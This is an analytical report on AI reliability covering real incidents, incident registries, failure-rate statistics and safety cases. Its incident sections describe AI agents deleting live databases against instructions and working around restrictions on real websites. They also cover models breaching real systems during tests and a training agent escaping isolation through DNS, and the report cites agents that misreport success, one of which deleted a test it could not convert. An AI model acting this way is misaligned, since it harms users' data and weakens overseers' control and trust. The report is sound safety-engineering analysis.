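On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the lane, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

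The human driver caused the first collision, but the dragging happened because a safety feature made the Cruise car pull over. Pulling over after a crash usually makes sense, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. It is safe only if nobody is under the car, and Cruise's software didn't establish that before moving. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

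Cruise's report to the federal safety regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later admitted to prosecutors that the report was false. An engineer who relied on it would have studied the first collision and missed the faulty fallback.

### Wrong advice and deleted databases

Air Canada's chatbot misstated the rules on bereavement fares to a customer, but also linked to the airline's page with the correct rules. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Pan and colleagues class the case mainly as a component failure. But the airline also lacked a control outside the chatbot. Routinely comparing the chatbot's answers with the policy page would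 probably have exposed the mistake.

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes, but it could issue several consequential commands without approval for each one. No permission rule stopped the deletion. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

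Other users have had similar losses. Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, published on a Russian security site, that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test environment and destroyed a database. The agent had unrestricted permissions, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. These are brief second-hand accounts, but in all three cases an agent had the power to destroy live data. A refund assistant should therefore have no permission to delete orders, regardless of its prompt.

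### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

Slightly worse answers are harder to notice than a deleted database. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how faults in the company's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

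The fault affected users unevenly, which the average did not show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups all failed to catch the problem. Benchmarks were a weak safeguard because misdirecting 0.8% of requests would have lowered a test score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer. That is less than the variation expected by chance, which is typically about 1.8 points for a model that normally scores 80% on 500 randomly chosen questions. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

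A repair exposed another of the three faults. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. That fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model settings, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

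In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One change was meant to delete old reasoning a single time, when a user returned to a session after an hour's break, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug.

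| Change | Days until first fix or reversal | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers (2025) | 30 | Worse answers |
| Faulty server setting (2025) | 8 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| New code that exposed the compiler fault (2025) | 9 or 10 | Wrong choice of tokens |
| Lower default reasoning effort (2026) | 34 | Less capable answers |
| Reasoning deleted on every turn (2026) | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
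| Length limits added to the prompt (2026) | 4 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, trading quality for speed. The length limits showed no problems in weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

### AI actions on real websites and systems

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways the company did not intend. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The false tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

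The spam label prevented the harm, but Anthropic had no effective barrier between a practice task and a real form. Detection was also slow. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the wider group of cases, some of them on US government sites, and rates their real-world impact as minimal. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

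More serious incidents had come to light in July. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company at first blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The tests lacked isolation, and a model instructed to attack a practice target needs a network that cannot reach real ones.

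### Incident registries

Registries collect such cases so that other developers can learn from them. One of the best known is the AI Incident Database, whose incident numbers had reached at least 1,697 by late 2026. It covers much more than unreliable AI. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners, misuse that would have been possible even if the system had worked perfectly.

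Kumar and colleagues built a narrower catalogue, the Agent Incident Registry, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they required each record to have a source and an exact supporting quotation. One person assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the first person's decisions, so the check does not measure how often independent reviewers would agree.

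The registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. It counts the Replit deletion as real harm but not EchoLeak, the flaw that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot expose data, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
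| Vulnerability reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

Developers can use the registry to look for gaps in their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. An agent could pass every test and still delete a database with no attacker involved, as happened on Replit.

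Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could influence what they collect and how they label it. Outsiders can use the published sources and quotations to check individual records, but not to find events that the search missed.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

Suppose users run N tasks, a share λ of them fail, and a share r of the failures become public. The expected number of public incidents is

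Nλr.

A registry contains only the number of public incidents, which is the product of the number of tasks run, the failure rate and the share of failures disclosed. If two vendors each have 20 public incidents, one may have run a million tasks and disclosed every failure, for a failure rate of 20 per million. The other may have run ten million tasks and disclosed one failure in a thousand, for a rate of 2,000 per million, a hundred times higher.

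The share of incidents that becomes public depends heavily on who is looking for them. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic checked its logs in July only after OpenAI disclosed that one of its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then found three incidents of its own. The earliest was from April, so any count published in June would have missed it.

A few active publishers can also change the statistics. Among the 336 registry records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. One security research website contributed 75 of these records, none of which involved real harm. Without them, the figure would be 31%.

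In the registry, real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems, compared with 8% for assistants. The registry doesn't support so large a difference in risk, because most of the assistant records came from researchers looking for vulnerabilities. Among attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, the shares are 91% (30 of 33) for autonomous systems and 86% (6 of 7) for assistants. Greater autonomy may well increase risk, but these records are not enough to show by how much.

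Registries are also a poor basis for comparing safeguards. If an approval step blocks 99 of 100 attempts to delete a database, the one that succeeds may be reported, while the 99 blocked attempts leave no public record. A registry would then show only the safeguard's failure. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not describe how any safeguard performed.

Anthropic's July review is rare in reporting both the number of incidents and the number of runs in which they occurred. Willison quotes the company's figures of three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one affected run in 23,500. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so the six are weaker evidence than six unrelated failures would be. It is also debatable whether all the runs should count, because a run without internet access could not have reached a real system. If only a tenth of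 the runs had internet access, the rate among those would be about one in 2,350. Neither rate applies to customers, who use the models for different tasks.

Researchers can estimate a rate if they examine every session in a sample, whether or not anyone complained. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2%. That is roughly 170 sessions, compared with 487 records of all kinds of agent incidents in a registry covering almost five years. In one example of overselling, an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. Few users would report this to a registry, even if they noticed. The sessions came from one public dataset and the research organisation's own work, so the 2% rate may not hold elsewhere.

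Engineers can list causes of failure without knowing how much the systems were used. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen and to include it in a failure analysis. Engineers still have to estimate how often it would happen in their own application.

### Failure reporting and corrective action

The failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system that older industries use, usually shortened to FRACAS, can start from a single incident. For the refund assistant, it might work like this after a customer receives the same refund twice:

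1. Staff record the failure, including the model version, prompt, tool calls, permissions, amount lost and number of requests handled.
2. Engineers reproduce it and find that the assistant repeated a payment after the payment service's reply got lost.
3. They correct the cause by giving each refund a unique number that the payment service checks.
4. They confirm that double payments have stopped and that the change has not blocked valid refunds.
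5. They look for the same weakness in other actions, such as sending replacement goods.

The fourth step takes more evidence than teams may expect. If the assistant used to pay twice in 3 of every 10,000 requests and the repair did nothing, it would still have a 5% chance of handling the next 10,000 without a double payment. For rarer failures, engineers can replay the incident. After a database deletion, for example, they can send the same command to a copy of the system and confirm that the permission rules block it.

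Engineers need logs, not just written accounts of incidents, to compare failure rates before and after a repair. The logs must link each failure to the system's version and exposure.

Anthropic's two accounts of degraded answers show what can go wrong at the fifth step. After the 2025 faults, the company promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems and better debugging tools. In 2026, its evaluations and internal use again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported. The new faults were in Claude Code and related products, not the underlying service, so the earlier repairs may have worked where Anthropic applied them. But its tests still missed some changes in quality that users noticed. Anthropic has since promised broader evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, more gradual releases, and more internal use of the exact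 version that customers have.

### What developers say they do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study of how teams keep agents dependable. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top development priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance.

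The teams mostly made agents dependable by restricting them. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams set out the sequence of work in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely. Some agents could only read data, and others worked in an isolated copy of a system until their changes passed a check.

Testing was less systematic. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and relied on user feedback, expert review or comparisons between versions in use. In the survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered the question used people to check outputs. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%.

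For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. They deliberately chose people from different fields, including telecommunications, defence, banking and cars, so the results show a range of views but not how common each one is. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does it consistently, and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that a system meets this standard. A developer of crew-planning software for airlines relied on measuring results in use, while a defence architect was willing to let agents try repeatedly until an answer fell within an acceptable margin of error.

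One interviewee described an incident with an underwater vehicle worth $5 million. Engineers had extended its autonomy without first repeating the controlled test cycle. In a later test, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shut-off, which worked. Repeating the cycle should have revealed the problem earlier. An architect of driver-assistance systems, who was working towards 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, said the field lacked the tools and methods to argue convincingly that AI meets such a target.

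In Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people who use Claude, unreliability was the concern they cited most often. The large sample makes it unlikely that this result is due to chance, but it cannot show how often Claude fails, because users may differ in how many bad answers they notice and how long they remember them.

### Where the surveys and incidents agree, and what both miss

The interviews and the incident record both suggest that ordinary tests miss important failures and that updates are a major cause of failure. One team in *Measuring Agents in Production* kept old models running because new ones could break its agent. Similarly, a change in the software around Claude could make its answers worse. The developers' preference for read-only access is a sensible response to the database deletions, although the surveys do not measure how many deletions it prevents.

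Incident reports and interviews both tend to miss failures that nobody noticed, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. In the interviews, a team whose agent handles insurance approvals learned about some mistakes only through later financial losses or delays for patients. If a refund assistant wrongly refuses customers who then give up, the shop won't know of a failure to record or to mention in an interview.

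*Measuring Agents in Production* also leaves abandoned projects out of its main results, so it cannot show which practices made the surviving ones succeed. If 68% of abandoned agents had also stopped within ten steps, that limit would not explain why the others survived. Companies that forbid interviews are missing too, and the survey respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' professional networks.

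Self-reports are also a poor measure of how well a practice works. A team can truthfully say that people check every output even if the reviewers approve nearly everything. The *Measuring Agents in Production* project is now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could show how well such checks work.

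## Safety cases: combining the evidence in a written argument

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results, field records, incident reports and proofs about code each support part of that claim. Engineers use the safety case to explain why the combined evidence is enough, so that other people can check the reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted them.

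A system can pass every separate assessment and still be unsafe. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from defence. Security testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Neither group notices that a specially designed sticker in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

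### Claims, evidence, arguments and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "no refund exceeds $200". Evidence is a record of facts that people can check, such as test results or a code review. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument as a bridge between what engineers know and what they want to establish. Large claims usually depend on smaller ones, so a safety case branches from the main claim at the top down to the evidence.

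A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a weakness in the evidence, such as a set of test requests with no gift returns. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a $250 refund in last week's records.

Evidence can agree with a claim and still be nearly worthless, if it would probably have turned up anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence e is if the claim c is true and if it is false. One measure of its weight is

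[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

A score near 1 means the evidence strongly supports the claim, zero means the evidence is worthless, and a negative score means it counts against the claim. Suppose a shop claims that at most one request in 1,000 leads to a forbidden payout. An assistant that makes one forbidden payout in 100,000 requests has a 97% chance of handling 3,000 test requests without a forbidden payout, while an assistant just over the limit has a 5% chance. Passing this test without a forbidden payout therefore scores about 0.9. If 80% of shops with good assistants hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and so do 70% of shops with bad ones, the certificate scores only 0.07. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to exact numbers, because people can seldom estimate these probabilities well.

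### A short case for the refund assistant

The shop's main claim could be that forbidden payouts in English-language chat about orders under $500 will cost it at most $2,000 a month on average. The argument is that the shop handles at most 10,000 requests a month, at most one in 1,000 leads to a forbidden payout, and no refund exceeds $200. Multiplying these limits gives $2,000.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
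|---|---|---|
| The shop has looked for the main ways to pay wrongly | Failure analysis and incident reports | Fraudsters invent new ones |
| No refund exceeds $200, and no day's total exceeds $3,000 | Review and tests of the payment code | Someone may add a way to pay that avoids this code |
| At most one request in 1,000 leads to a forbidden payout | 3,000 test requests without one | Future requests may differ |
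| Tool faults rarely cause forbidden payouts | Tests with injected faults | Outdated records look normal |
| The shop handles at most 10,000 requests a month | Traffic records | The January rush |
| The shop runs the version it tested | Release records, which an outside auditor samples | The vendor may change the model silently |

The request test gives a failure rate, but only for requests like those in the test. The payment code sets a firmer limit because it works regardless of the model's output. Fault tests cover events too rare to appear often among 3,000 ordinary requests. Incident reports don't give a failure rate, but they are useful for choosing what to test.

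The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the test results to next month's requests. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish what engineers measured from the useful claim they want to make, and ask for a theory that connects the two. The shop's theory is random sampling, which assumes that future requests resemble the sample. Fraudsters break this assumption when they find a story that works and repeat it. If they obtained forbidden payouts in 1% of requests, the shop could lose $20,000 a month.

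Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how much harm a wrong approval could do before anyone notices. With the $3,000 daily limit, the shop would lose at most $9,000 if it noticed within three days, but up to $90,000 if it waited for a monthly review. Daily checks may therefore be more worthwhile than running another thousand test requests.

Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If an assessor thinks each of the six supporting claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. The assessor can't use the 95% confidence from the request test in this sum without first applying a method like conservative Bayesian inference to turn the test result into a probability that the claim is true. Some researchers have proposed formulas for calculating confidence in a whole safety case, but Graydon and Holloway of NASA showed in 2017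 that these can give implausible results.

### UL 4600, AMLAS and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires the developer to produce a safety case, have it independently assessed, and consider the many hazards and pitfalls that the standard lists. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it sets no maximum crash rate.

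Its safety performance indicators are measurements with thresholds, and each shows whether a particular claim in the argument still holds in use. For example, a carmaker might claim that its software rarely loses track of pedestrians, and count how often this happens per 1,000 miles. If the count exceeds the threshold, the carmaker has to correct the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt. The refund shop could track gift returns, with a threshold of 2% of requests. When they exceeded it in January, the shop would learn that its test no longer matched its traffic, possibly before it made any wrong payouts.

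AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component must do to keep the whole system safe.
2. Turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. Specify and collect suitable data.
4. Train the model, and justify the choices made.
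5. Test the model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Install it in the system, and check that it still meets its requirements there.

At each stage of AMLAS, the team fills in a template for part of the argument. For a pedestrian detector, the team would argue at the data stage that the images show enough people in dark coats at dusk. AMLAS suits a company that trains its own model for one purpose. A shop that pays to use another company's language model can't complete the third and fourth stages, which cover data and training, because it doesn't control the training and may know little about the data.

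Dong and colleagues add numbers to this kind of safety case. They use hazard analysis and fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, to divide a safety target for the whole system into targets for its learned components. To decide what risk is acceptable, they suggest requiring the system to be at least as safe as a human or a system without AI.

Assurance 2.0 is a stricter way to write the argument, in which each claim must follow logically from the claims that support it. The shop's $2,000 limit follows by arithmetic from its limits on traffic, forbidden payouts and refund size, but would not follow without the traffic limit. Authors must also search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe.

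Bloomfield and Rushby accept a case only if its authors have examined every doubt they can identify and either answered it or consciously accepted the remaining risk. The shop can't rule out a new kind of fraud, so it would have to record this as an accepted risk, limited by the daily cap. The whole case depends on future customers resembling the test sample. Strict logic doesn't ensure that they will, but it makes this dependence harder to hide.

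### The Nimrod review and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. He also criticised military safety cases in general as long, bureaucratic documents that had become paper exercises. He proposed replacing them with shorter "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that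 the ministry considered and rejected this.

The assumption that the Nimrod was safe is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information as supporting existing beliefs. Safety cases may encourage this bias, since their authors set out to show that a system is safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

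The best evidence on reducing the bias comes from psychology. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked students with strong views on the death penalty to judge research for and against it. Telling them to be objective made little difference. They became less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This supports the use of counter-cases, although the experiment tested students judging social research rather than engineers judging their own product.

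Researchers have barely measured whether safety cases prevent accidents. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases in 2006 and found fallacious reasoning, but a flawed argument can still describe a safe system. Accident statistics are also hard to interpret. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster, but it changed the regulator and many other rules at about the same time. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in a common graphical notation, which shows only that the method is popular.

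Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The accidents came from mistakes in the requirements. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This record reflects aviation's whole development process, so it can't show how much a written argument helps, but it suggests that reviewers should spend more time looking for overlooked hazards than rechecking test results.

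### How defenders respond

Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that the Nimrod's was badly done and that, according to the review, a good one would have saved the aircraft. Because the method works only when people do it well, it also needs some way to detect bad safety cases.

One remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. The Nimrod's safety case was flawed even though it had an independent adviser, so formal independence is not enough. Reviewers also need access to the evidence, time to examine it and the power to withhold approval. A company could test its reviewers by planting flaws in a safety case and counting how many they find, just as the refund shop can plant wrong recommendations among those its staff review.

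Listing defeaters explicitly also helps, because a reviewer can see which objections the authors considered and which they missed. Authors could still fill the list with objections that are easy to answer, so outsiders should add their own.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is the intention, but Greenblatt's concern still applies if a company writes the argument after deciding to release the model.

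### Safety cases at AI developers

Developers of the most capable AI models became more interested in safety cases in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments both to encourage companies to write safety cases and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both referred to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* warns that developers may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public. Traditional safety engineering starts by describing the system's surroundings and analyzing hazards, and ends with verification and a safety case. A company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it, so it can't do the early steps fully. Nobody understands a learned model well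 enough to do the later verification properly. The refund shop knows its refund policy but not the model, so a convincing case needs information from both the shop and its vendor.

Bloomfield and Rushby also complained that the company and government frameworks they examined relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, and did not mention guards or layers of protection. That criticism is now partly out of date, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a system of protection from training to public release. Its four layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), are training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release.

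OpenAI had already published early guidelines for safety cases in September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It also said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This is stricter than requiring a case only before release, and it makes sense because a model can do harm during training.

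Feakins and colleagues would welcome that change. They criticise AI developers' safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because test aircraft didn't crash. They also found a published template that supports the claim "no risk of novel cyberattack" with evidence but gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

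Their own sample case covers two dangers: a model that only appears to share its developers' goals, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. But its top claim is that the system will not lead to any catastrophic impact, and controlling two dangers does not establish that. The example is only an illustration. A real case would need evidence that the list of dangers was complete enough.

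Lee and colleagues offer templates for problems common in AI, including tasks with no agreed right answer. A developer can then argue that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. For example, the shop could compare the assistant's decisions about worn jackets with those of its staff. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the comparison, and few shops have measured how often their staff make mistakes.

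Long (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, arguing that applying these methods to very capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. Engineers first have to decide what belongs to the system and what to its surroundings. If they draw the boundary too tightly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. This problem is serious for a general-purpose agent with internet access, but less serious for an assistant with one policy, a few tools and a payment limit.

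AI developers have also started bringing in outside reviewers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. They have more access than reviewers who see only a finished document, but the arrangement is too new to show whether the four groups can change the company's decisions.

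### Why a safety case expires

A safety case applies to one version of a system in one setting. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks test results. Engineers validated it thoroughly against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed slightly. Unless the engineers know more about the changes, the earlier validation has no value as evidence for the new requirements, because its results would be the same whether or not the program could check those requirements correctly.

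AI applications often face this problem because, as Lee and colleagues note, another company may update the model and the application's owner can't control those updates. For the refund assistant, different changes affect different parts of the safety case.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Request tests and fault tests | Review of the payment code |
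| Longer refund period | Tests of requests near the deadline, and the code that checks dates | Payment limits |
| New tool that issues gift cards | Payment limits, request tests and failure analysis | Traffic records |
| More gift returns | The comparison between test requests and real ones | Payment limits and release records |

Kapusta and colleagues recommend repeating the assessment both at regular intervals and after particular events. Suppose the shop's vendor announces a new model. A triggered review could go as follows:

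1. The shop keeps the old model running, if it can, and marks every claim whose evidence came from that model.
2. It tests the new model on fresh requests and repeats the fault tests.
3. Someone outside the project looks for new defeaters, such as a change in how the model handles angry customers.
4. The person responsible for the risk approves the new model, restricts it or rejects it.

The shop can switch before it finishes all 3,000 request tests. After 300 clean requests, it can claim at most one forbidden payout in 100. If it temporarily lowers the maximum refund from $200 to $20 and sends larger refunds to staff, the expected loss is still at most 10,000 × 1/100 × $20, or $2,000 a month. It can restore the old limit when it completes the remaining tests. A tighter guard can therefore replace some of the missing evidence for a while, though it creates more work for staff.

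Some changes go unnoticed, so a case should also have an expiry date. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the framework itself at least once a year and must update its reports on models when their capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Software can make such reviews faster by linking each claim to its latest test results. Bloomfield and Rushby worked on such tools and think more automation is feasible, though some of the tools are still immature.

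OpenAI had to do an unplanned review in September 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and used the system that translates website names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job was not stopped for another two and a half hours.

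The incident disproved the claim that the agent could not reach the internet. It supported the claim that monitoring would detect an escape quickly, but cast doubt on whether staff could stop one quickly. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. A central control can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also keeps testing the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out.
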